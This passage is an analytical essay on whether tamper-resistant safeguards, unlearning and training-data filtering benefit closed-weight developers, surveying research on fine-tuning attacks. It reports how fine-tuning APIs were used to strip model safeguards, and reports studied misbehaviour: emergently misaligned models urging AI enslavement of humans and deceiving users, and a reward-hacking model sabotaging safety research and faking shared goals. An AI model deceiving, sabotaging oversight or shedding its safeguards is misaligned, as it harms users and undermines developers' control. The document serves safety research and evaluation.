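Counting steps also leaves out attacks that involve no fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two simple attacks of this kind on TAR and on SEAM, a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM answered at most 2 per cent of the harmful requests in each of three benchmarks before the attacks, and between 73 and 96 per cent after the stronger one.

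TAR mostly held up better. The success rate rose from 5 to 26 per cent on one benchmark, from 4 to 62 per cent on another and from 29 to 33 per cent on the third. But TAR also cut the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4 per cent, while SEAM cut it only to 63.0.

Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of 96 variants worked on a given request. When they chose a single variant in advance, the success rate against TAR fell from 26 per cent to 6. In a separate experiment on the same benchmark and a model of the same type, but with a different set-up, the attack succeeded against TAR 83 per cent of the time. This wide spread supports the warning from Qi and colleagues that results depend heavily on the details of a test. Kuo and colleagues also used TAR to protect refusals, where it had always been weaker, and their simulated attacks had only 4 to 16 steps instead of 64. Their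 results therefore provide little evidence about how well TAR blocks access to dangerous knowledge. Adding their own defence helped, but no combination brought harmful answers back down to the level before the attack.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with three open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Harmful answers increased substantially under attacks that did not change the weights. Only the smallest model had a safeguard that makes harmful fine-tuning backfire, so the study is a limited test of tamper-resistant training. It recommends that developers test separately for attacks through prompts, internal values and weights before a release. The developer of a closed model also faces attacks through prompts, but outsiders cannot reach the model's internal values.

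### What a closed developer would gain

If a developer keeps its weights secure and offers no fine-tuning service, its customers can attack the model only through prompts. Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR does not train against such attacks, and they suggest combining it with defences that do in future work. Any protection that TAR gives against prompts comes from making the model worse at the dangerous subject, which ordinary unlearning does about as well.

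The earlier results show that TAR would be a worse choice than RMU for a closed developer. In biology, TAR lowered dangerous knowledge by 3 points more than RMU did, but it also lowered general knowledge by 11 points more. In chemistry, TAR did worse than RMU on both measures. In cybersecurity, TAR's dangerous-knowledge score was 6 points lower than RMU's, but this was slightly below the level of guessing, and general knowledge fell by another 6 points. TAR's advantage appears only after fine-tuning attacks, which this developer's customers cannot carry out.

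This conclusion holds even if the developer's external safeguards are not very good. If a customer gets a dangerous question past a filter, the developer needs a better filter, a model that refuses more reliably, or a model that lacks the knowledge. Resistance to fine-tuning would not have stopped that customer, who only used a prompt. A filter can also block questions about dangerous biology without making the model worse at unrelated tasks such as arithmetic.

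There is little evidence of what closed developers think of such training. The durability study has ten authors, of whom four had a Google affiliation and two had grants from OpenAI. That suggests some interest in whether these defences work, but it doesn't show that either company uses them. Both companies also publish open-weight models, so the interest may have nothing to do with their closed ones. The TAR paper's acknowledgements list the Center for AI Safety and academic supercomputing centres as providers of computing power, but no closed developer.

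Even a clear finding that closed developers avoid TAR would not settle whether it is worth having in a closed model. The ten open-weight developers that Casper and colleagues surveyed did not mention such training either, although they have the most obvious use for it. The damage to a model's abilities might be enough to deter both groups.

### Which of the researchers' reasons survive without release

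TAR's designers justify their work almost entirely by open release. Mantas Mazeika, who supervised the project and gave the talk *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, said that open weights spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few hands, but that publishing a model also gives it to terrorist groups and "death cults". Tamper resistance is meant to keep the benefits while reducing the danger. A developer that has decided not to publish its model does not face this trade-off.

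The paper adds a legal reason. American developers have a duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, so they might be liable if strangers can easily adapt their models for serious crimes. Qi and colleagues make the same point and mention SB 1047, a California bill that did not become law. This reason mostly disappears if strangers cannot adapt the model. Qi and colleagues also fear that governments will restrict or ban open weights if nobody finds meaningful safeguards. That gives supporters of open models a reason to fund the research, but someone still undecided about open models cannot count avoiding such restrictions as a benefit of any particular release.

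Their other reasons are more convincing. They argue that as open models catch up with closed ones, protecting only the closed ones will do little to reduce overall misuse. This remains true if one company keeps its weights private while others publish theirs, so society may still want the research. But the argument gives that company no reason to put TAR into its own model, because that wouldn't protect anyone else's.

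Two of the reasons do apply to the company's own model. Customers may be able to fine-tune it through an API, and thieves may steal the weights. Qi and colleagues describe durable safeguards as an additional layer of protection if a closed model leaks. But TAR in its present form would give honest customers a worse model even if nobody ever stole the weights, and it would only add perhaps a few hundred steps to a thief's fine-tuning.

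Protection against accidents is a more modest use that does not depend on release either. Companies adapt closed models for new tasks, and that training can unintentionally weaken safeguards. The evidence on whether TAR would help is mixed. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biology model on economics texts, its economics score rose from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its score for dangerous biology rose only from 28.1 to 30.1. But Qi and colleagues, as described above, restored most of the dangerous knowledge with other harmless text. Tamirisa and colleagues also warn that a well-meaning user whose training data includes some of the blocked material may badly damage the model. This problem would be more likely for a company that adapts models for biologists than for one that adapts them for economists.

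For a developer with secure weights and no fine-tuning service, v, the worth of the research without release, is close to zero for TAR. The objection is therefore right that nearly all of the method's worth depends on release. But r, the fraction of the added harm that the safeguard prevents, may also be small, because several hundred fine-tuning steps cost an attacker so little. Suppose that open release would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year, as in Greenblatt's estimate, and that safeguards like TAR prevented 1 per cent of them, or 1,000. If the same research also prevented 1,000 deaths a year by protecting stolen or customised closed models, only half of its worth would depend on release. The 1 per cent and the 1,000 deaths prevented through closed models are invented figures, but they show that even a small use in closed models could matter as long as the protection for open ones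 remains this weak.

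## Whether removing dangerous knowledge is worth doing in a closed model

TAR adds little to a closed model because customers cannot change the weights. But a customer may be able to extract dangerous knowledge with only a well-written prompt. If the prompt gets past the model's refusals and the developer's filters, the amount of help the customer gets depends on what the model knows. A closed developer may therefore want to remove dangerous knowledge even if it never releases the weights. Whether removal is worth doing depends on how well it works and how much less useful it makes the model for honest users.

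### Hiding knowledge and removing it

Unlearning can make a fact hard to get out of a model without erasing it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) explains the difference with a question that nobody could answer by reasoning alone, which is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. It began in 1948. If unlearning removes that fact, the weights afterwards should look the same as they would if the answer were 1949, apart from the randomness of training. The weights and the answer then have zero mutual information, which means that someone who studied the weights would learn nothing about the answer.

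RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method that did better than TAR for closed models, shows how unlearning can fall short of this. It needs some text on the subject to forget and some on subjects to keep. As a model reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. RMU picks a random list r and fine-tunes the model to make this sum as small as possible:

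‖h(x_forget) − r‖² + α · ‖h(x_keep) − h₀(x_keep)‖²

h(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer when the model reads text x, h₀(x) for those of the original model, and the double bars for the distance between two lists of activations. The left-hand part pulls the activations for dangerous text towards r, which carries no meaning, so later layers get little useful information. The right-hand part keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values, and α sets how much weight this part gets. The model can lower the sum without erasing any facts, by learning to recognise dangerous biology and scramble its own activations.

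To test for hidden facts, Deeb and Roger retrain a model on some of the facts it should have forgotten and then ask it about others. The facts must be unrelated, so that learning some doesn't help the model guess the rest. If the model then does well on the facts left out of the retraining, those facts must still have been in its weights.

They tried this on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using the years of major 20th-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. In each case they unlearned five groups of 157 facts, retrained the model on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. Besides RMU, they tested training on wrong answers and a method that trains the model to predict the forbidden text badly and other text well. They looked at versions of each method that reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5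 per cent.

After the same retraining, the unlearned models scored at least 88 per cent as high as the original model. The retraining itself did not supply the answers, at least in the one case where Deeb and Roger could be sure the facts were unrelated. They invented people with random birth years, and a model that had never seen these people scored only 31.2 per cent after retraining on some of them, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

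When the researchers taught the model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovered share below 35 per cent. Facts from fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts from a model's original training, so tests of unlearning that use newly taught facts can make a method look better than it is.

A high score after retraining shows that the knowledge is still in the model, but a low score does not prove that it has been removed, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might also pass. The test also needs separate facts, so it does not work for a skill such as programming.

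### Distilling an unlearned model

If unlearning leaves the knowledge in a model's weights, a developer can train new weights to copy the model's behaviour. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to unlearn a subject in the usual way. They then trained a second model of the same design, starting from random weights, to give the same next-word probabilities as the first. The second model learns to behave like the first without receiving the knowledge that remains hidden in the first model's weights.

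They tested this on small models, including one with 100 million weights that had learned English and Korean, with Korean standing in for the dangerous subject. When they fine-tuned the models on Korean again, the distilled ones relearned it much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model never trained on Korean. Similar experiments with arithmetic, which tried to remove multiplication and division, mostly gave the same result.

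Another experiment shows that a model can retain knowledge that its outputs don't reveal. The researchers trained the bilingual model to imitate one that had never seen Korean, until their outputs were almost identical. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the model it was imitating. A model trained from random weights to do the same imitation did not have this advantage.

Training a new model takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise and repairing it by distillation. More damage made the removal more robust, but the repair then took more computing. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. The results were weaker on Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights. Dangerous knowledge became harder to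 recover, but the general knowledge score fell by almost 5 per cent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they did too little distillation.

Companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. If the developer of a closed model already plans to do this, it could make the large model unlearn a subject first, at little extra cost.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

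A developer can also avoid teaching the model the dangerous material at all. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Each model read 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers' filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms from a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused. It keeps any document with fewer than two of the terms. About 92 per cent of documents get through this way.
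2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents, estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted material, and rejects those above a threshold.

Because the classifier processes so few documents, running it took only about 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model. But for the first 500 billion tokens of training, the researchers didn't use the classifier for either of their main filtered models. They removed every document that the term search had flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of all documents. For one of the two models, they used the classifier in the last 50 billion tokens, which reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent.

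Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, well above chance, so the researchers also had to make the test harder to game. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

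The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations much as RMU does.

Filtering failed when the missing facts were in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the summaries, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of methods worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

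OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company's study of how dangerous fine-tuning could make the model, says that OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Casper and colleagues report that this filtering was ineffective, and suggest that the results of filtering may depend on the details of how a developer does it. A model can still learn a lot from half a dataset. The larger of the two gpt-oss models is also many times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may need less text to learn a subject. Outsiders cannot tell which difference mattered, because developers often do not publish how much text they removed.

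### The cost of putting the knowledge back

The estimate of about $200 to undo the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* may be too high. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts it at $50. The four fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors, so a single attack needs at most about 10 processor-hours, at $5 an hour. At that rate, all four would have cost about $170.

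To hold off an attacker with $10,000 for three years, with costs falling 4.2-fold a year, a safeguard would have to cost about $741,000 to break today ($10,000 × 4.2³). That is 3,700 times the $200 estimate and almost 15,000 times the $50 one. If hardware keeps getting cheaper but algorithms stop improving, costs fall only 1.4-fold a year, and the safeguard has to cost about $27,000 to break today.

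The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Fine-tuning gets cheaper as fast as training from scratch does, which is what the estimate for algorithms measures.
- Ten thousand steps bring back the knowledge that matters, and multiple-choice scores are a fair guide to it.
- The attacker already has suitable training text and the skill to use it.

The assumption about training text may be the weakest. Creating WMDP's questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data. The $50 of computing would then be a tiny part of the total cost. But once one attacker shares the data or the altered model, other attackers don't have to pay for the data.

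Larger models might also take more computing to attack. Maiwald and colleagues tested this with protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of five sizes without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing proteins. The computing needed to restore the models' ability to predict viral sequences rose 9- to 16-fold between 150 million and 650 million weights, a 4.3-fold increase in size, but only 3- to 6-fold between 650 million and 3 billion, a 4.6-fold increase. Restoring even the largest model cost no more than about $80.

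The table starts from *Deep Ignorance*'s 6.9 billion weights and shows how large a model would have to be for an attack to cost $741,000 today. The top row is close to the slower growth in the protein models, and the middle row is close to the faster growth.

| How the cost of an attack grows | Size needed if undoing *Deep Ignorance* costs $200 | Size needed if it costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 26 trillion weights | 102 trillion weights |
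| With size to the power 1.5 | 1.7 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| With the square of size | 420 billion | 840 billion |

Extending a trend from small protein models to huge language models is very speculative, but the table shows how much depends on whether the trend holds. Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, does not think filtering can protect open weights by itself. O'Brien worries in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution when attackers can still fine-tune a model on the missing material or put it in the prompt.

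These costs don't matter to a closed developer whose weights stay secure, so its removal method can meet a lower standard than one used on an open model.

### What closed developers do

Before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI had already filtered the training data for GPT-4o, a closed model, and it reused those filters for gpt-oss. Few other details are public. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that AI companies could easily afford such work but are "incredibly secretive" about it.

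In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text from which a classifier had removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At the threshold they chose, the filtered model scored 30.8 per cent on dangerous questions, compared with 33.7 per cent for the unfiltered model. They call this a 33 per cent reduction because they count only the part of the score above guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. General knowledge, programming and other harmless abilities did not decline significantly.

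The effect is small, and the unfiltered model's score was already not far above chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about filtering in a model with a lot of dangerous knowledge. It also showed that choosing a filter is hard. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents used a large model with written instructions, but adding it to the filter as a second check slightly raised the trained model's score on dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that real training text differs too much from the artificial documents.

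Anthropic's reasons for the work do not depend on open release. Chen and colleagues cite the company's commitment to limit how much dangerous information its models spread, and the difficulty of removing knowledge after training. They also suggest leaving papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work out of the training data, which might make a model less able or less inclined to do these things. Monitoring customers would not address that risk, because it comes from the model.

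Anthropic later became less enthusiastic about filtering. An employee who works on preventing misuse said publicly that removing only text about chemical and biological weapons had made relatively little difference to what models could do. Removing enough text to make a larger difference would probably have meant losing a broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful to scientists. The employee also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research online, and said that Anthropic preferred classifiers that monitor conversations. Anthropic has not published the experiments behind this judgement, so outsiders cannot check whether a better filter would have changed it.

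Researchers at Anthropic have also worked on a way to avoid choosing between removing too little knowledge and too much. Their method, described in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), reserves a small part of the model for the dangerous subject. Text that a classifier labels as dangerous changes only the weights in that part. For some of the harmless text, the reserved part is switched off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label can change any of the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

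This makes labelling mistakes less damaging than they are with filtering. In one experiment, researchers tried to remove a model's knowledge of Spanish, and the classifier missed a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. Most of what the model learned from the missed text still ended up in the reserved part. After the researchers deleted that part, the model knew only as much Spanish as if it had read 965,000 tokens of it.

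In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a strictly filtered model, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU. Training needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general ability. The models were too small to test for dangerous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues also expect the method to fail, as filtering does, when someone supplies the missing facts in a prompt.

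The modular method from AE Studio and Anthropic gives each subject its own removable part. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can switch each module on or off for a particular customer, so a hospital laboratory could have virology without cybersecurity. Filtering would require training a separate model for every combination, so for five combinations the modular method costs a fifth as much to train.

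In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering, and the gap between models with and without the knowledge was wider in larger models. The researchers tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. That is a weak test for an open model, but the weakness matters less for a closed one. Switching modules on for some customers and off for others works only if the developer keeps the weights private, because anyone who downloaded the whole model could switch everything on. A developer who wanted to release the weights would have to delete the dangerous modules first, so trusted users would lose them too.

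### Whether missing knowledge helps when other safeguards fail

Knowledge that is suppressed but not removed is a risk even when nobody outside can access the weights. Deeb and Roger point out that RMU resisted many automated prompt attacks, yet people still extracted the information with handwritten prompts. Developers can't test every possible prompt, but if the knowledge is really gone, no prompt can extract it unless someone supplies it again.

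*Deep Ignorance* offers some direct evidence from two attacks on its models. One put 16 example questions and answers in the prompt, and the other used a program to search for text that would draw out the right answer. Filtered models gave away less than unfiltered ones under both attacks. Circuit breaking did better than filtering against the examples but worse against the automated search. Adding it to a filtered model made the examples ineffective. A closed developer could use both filtering and circuit breaking.

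The main weakness of removing dangerous knowledge from a closed model is that many closed models can search the web. A model that lacks a fact may find it in seconds, so the developer then needs to filter searches or answers, which it might have needed to do anyway. *Deep Ignorance* argues that if the information is that easy to find, people could look it up themselves and the model adds little. This is right for a single fact but less convincing for a long procedure scattered over dozens of papers, because much of the model's help would be in finding the pieces and fitting them together.

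How much removal adds also depends on how often the other safeguards fail. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year try to get help with a weapon, and filters and refusals stop 980 of them. If removing the knowledge would stop three quarters of the remaining 20, it stops 15 more people. If better filters raise the 980 to 999, removal stops at most one more. A developer that trusts its filters might therefore see little reason to remove knowledge as well.

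Removing dangerous knowledge makes a model less useful to honest users, whether or not anyone attacks it. Shilov and colleagues report that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch 98 per cent of the unwanted documents, more than half of what it flags is harmless. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Multiple-choice tests may miss much of the loss to specialists, since someone designing a vaccine needs more than textbook biology.

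The protein models show that a filter can also remove the wrong things. When Maiwald and colleagues left out all viral proteins, their largest model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Its predictions hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. Such a filter would make the model less useful to HIV researchers but do almost nothing to stop someone working on a dangerous flu.

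When closed developers remove dangerous knowledge, they can limit what legitimate users lose in ways that publishers of open models cannot. Shilov and colleagues point out that one training run with their method produces both a full model for trusted users and a safer one for everyone else. *Deep Ignorance* suggests giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive papers only when it is working for someone the developer trusts. This setup makes use of the model's ability to use facts from the prompt, which is a weakness in an open model. The developer still has to decide whom to trust, and a fraudulent customer who passes the checks gets the same access as a trusted user.

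The objection is therefore much weaker for removing knowledge than for TAR. Closed developers have filtered their own models and funded research on removable knowledge, and they would have reasons to do so even if nobody published weights. The value of the research without release, v, is clearly above zero, though better classifiers would lower it. The effort to make removal withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning depends more on release. A developer with secure weights and no fine-tuning service only needs to ensure that prompts can't elicit the knowledge, and stronger removal mainly protects models that other people can retrain.

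## What fine-tuning attacks show about closed models

TAR and lasting removal of knowledge add little protection to a closed model if nobody outside the company can fine-tune it. But several closed developers have let customers fine-tune their models through APIs, and researchers have used these APIs to strip the models' safeguards without access to the weights. The usefulness of research on these attacks to a closed developer depends on how well the developer can stop them and whether it needs to offer fine-tuning at all.

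### From uploaded examples to a hosted model

To fine-tune a closed model, a customer uploads a file of examples, each of which pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The customer then picks a model and starts a job, which takes minutes or hours. The sample job in the guide took about 15 minutes. When the job finishes, the customer receives the new model's name, not its weights, and sends the model prompts over the internet as with any other closed model.

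Google's service works similarly. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Customers can choose the size of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed.

All of this happens on the provider's servers, so the provider can intervene at several points, including by checking the examples before training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, describes an automatic scan for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the scan finds anything above a set level of severity, the fine-tuning job fails.

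The provider can also test the finished model before letting the customer use it. OpenAI tests each model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the model and blocks it if too many answers are harmful. These checks stop some jobs. In 2025, customers complained on OpenAI's forum that it had rejected training files as unsafe and that jobs had failed because of unsafe outputs, though the complaints don't show whether any of these customers meant harm.

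Once the model is in use, the provider can filter its answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. In November 2026 Google added labels that companies reselling access to Gemini can use to attach an anonymous ID to each of their users. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, these labels help Google act against one user instead of a reseller's whole project. As a last resort, the provider can shut the service down.

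### Attacks through fine-tuning APIs

The best-known early study is now mainly of historical interest, because both the models and the checks have changed. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and an open-weight Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. A policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI reports that 10 harmful examples were enough to override many of the safeguards in both models, at a cost of $0.20 through OpenAI's API. The models then answered many kinds of harmful request that the examples had not covered, which suggested that fine-tuning had weakened their refusals in general rather than taught them anything new. Undoing the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost far more, partly because the attacker would have to supply knowledge that the model lacks.

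The 2023 study also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to about 30 per cent of the test requests, up from about 5 per cent. The Llama model's rate rose from almost zero to about 16 per cent. A company could therefore weaken safeguards by accident while trying to build a better customer service assistant. Scanning the training data would not reveal the problem, because the data contains nothing harmful, but testing the fine-tuned model might.

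Two years later, closed developers' services were still vulnerable. In February 2025, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. For comparison, it also tested an open-weight, 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

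The researchers used StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores whether a model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and the highest score was 6 per cent. After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, all four scored above 80 per cent. The providers' checks did not stop the attacks, and the closed models ended up about as compliant as the open one.

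High scores on such a benchmark can exaggerate what an attacker gains. One version of the Llama model scored over 93 per cent, but it had stopped reasoning and gave much worse answers. The researchers therefore read a sample of answers from the version they reported and found that most were detailed.

A fuller study in July, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), reported that fine-tuned models from all three companies complied fully with requests for help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Newer models appeared more vulnerable than older ones. The researchers called for tamper-resistant safeguards and advised companies to assume that releasing any fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", an equally capable model that will help with anything.

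For closed models, the case for tamper-resistant safeguards is weaker than the July study suggests. In February, Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter on the closed models' answers would have protected against the attacks they used, and that developers "barely seem to be even trying". They also warned that nobody knows how to guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the three companies neglected an available defence, but they don't show that a closed developer with good filters would also need safeguards trained into the weights.

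### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and did not mention it. The examples contained no discussion of ethics, politics or AI.

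The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model's output included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice and attempts to deceive people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task.

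The researchers ran several comparisons to find the cause. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. It seemed to matter that the assistant was quietly harming someone who trusted it.

Unlike a model altered by an ordinary fine-tuning attack, this one still refused most openly harmful requests, but it brought up hostile ideas in reply to innocent questions. Some versions misbehaved only under particular conditions, so a provider's tests could miss the problem. Several open-weight models also showed the effect, though less often than GPT-4o. It was clearest in a Qwen programming model with 32 billion weights.

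OpenAI's 13 test categories cover violent, hateful or illegal content, so a model that praised violence would probably fail the tests. None of the categories covers a model that deceives its users or seeks power over people.

### What open weights revealed about the cause

Betley and colleagues could change GPT-4o and question it but could not see its activations, whereas researchers with open-weight models could look inside the model for the cause. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. According to the summary in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A single adapter of the smallest possible kind, which can push a model's activations in only one direction, was enough to produce it. A very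 simple change inside the model can therefore affect its answers on many subjects.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The change in activations for prompts like those in the training data overlapped moderately to strongly with the change for unrelated test questions. This helps explain how training on one subject can change answers about another. Activations before fine-tuning also helped predict which questions would later get bad answers, so part of the pattern was already present in the original model.

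Models seem to learn the broad behaviour more easily than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule for one of the narrow tasks, but found no strong version that learned the task as well and behaved better elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues, whose work *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* also cites, confined the bad behaviour to one subject by adding a penalty for changing the model's next-word probabilities on other subjects. Without the penalty, training settled on the broad behaviour, which required a smaller change to the weights and was more stable.

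Access to activations also allows researchers to try repairs. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. They then pushed the model towards honesty with activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. They had calculated the direction of the push from the model before fine-tuning, and it still worked afterwards. The two versions of the method cut misaligned answers to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent. The model's score on a test of honesty, which fine-tuning had lowered from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent, rose to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent.

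The better of these repairs still left about a fifth of the answers misaligned, so a provider could not rely on steering alone. A provider could steer a closed model on its own servers, but the experiment doesn't show whether steering would work as well there.

### How closed developers used the findings

OpenAI has GPT-4o's weights, so it could study the problem in that model directly. Its paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern that it linked to a "toxic persona", roughly the voice of a morally bad character. The strength of this pattern could predict whether a model would become misaligned. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. A provider could measure the pattern to check customers' models and use the further fine-tuning to repair its own.

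For *Persona Vectors* (2025), Anthropic researchers and their collaborators studied two open-weight models, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They found directions in the models' activations that correspond to traits such as malice and sycophancy, and used them to flag training examples likely to strengthen those traits. This method might catch examples that a text-only filter would miss.

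Another Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), shows why a developer would care about emergent misalignment even if no customer could fine-tune its models. Researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in real training, and the model also began to sabotage safety research and pretend to share its developers' goals. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented these other behaviors, although the model still learned to cheat. This fits what Betley and colleagues had found with the computer security class. Anthropic reported that it had begun to use the technique in training Claude.

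The objection fails for this part of the research. Every developer fine-tunes its own models before offering them, so accidental harm from fine-tuning would be a problem even if nobody published weights or sold fine-tuning as a service. The value of this research without release, which we called v earlier, is therefore high.

The research is not necessarily a strong reason to publish the next large model. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect mainly through an API, OpenAI investigated it with its own weights, and outsiders studied its cause in models that were already public, some of them small.

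### Whether a developer can simply withdraw the service

A defender of the objection can reply that attacks through a fine-tuning API are also a risk the developer chose to create. A company worried about these attacks can stop offering fine-tuning, and until it does, its filters and monitoring still apply to every customised model.

Developers of closed models can withdraw fine-tuning access, as OpenAI is doing. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organisations that had not used it before. In July it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from anyone. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a second service, which trains a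 model by scoring its answers. That service supported only o4-mini, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

Customers can still fine-tune some of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. In February 2026, Microsoft announced on its company blog that current customers could fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for longer (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). It plans to allow fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027. In May 2026, it announced fine-tuning of GPT-5 with restricted access.

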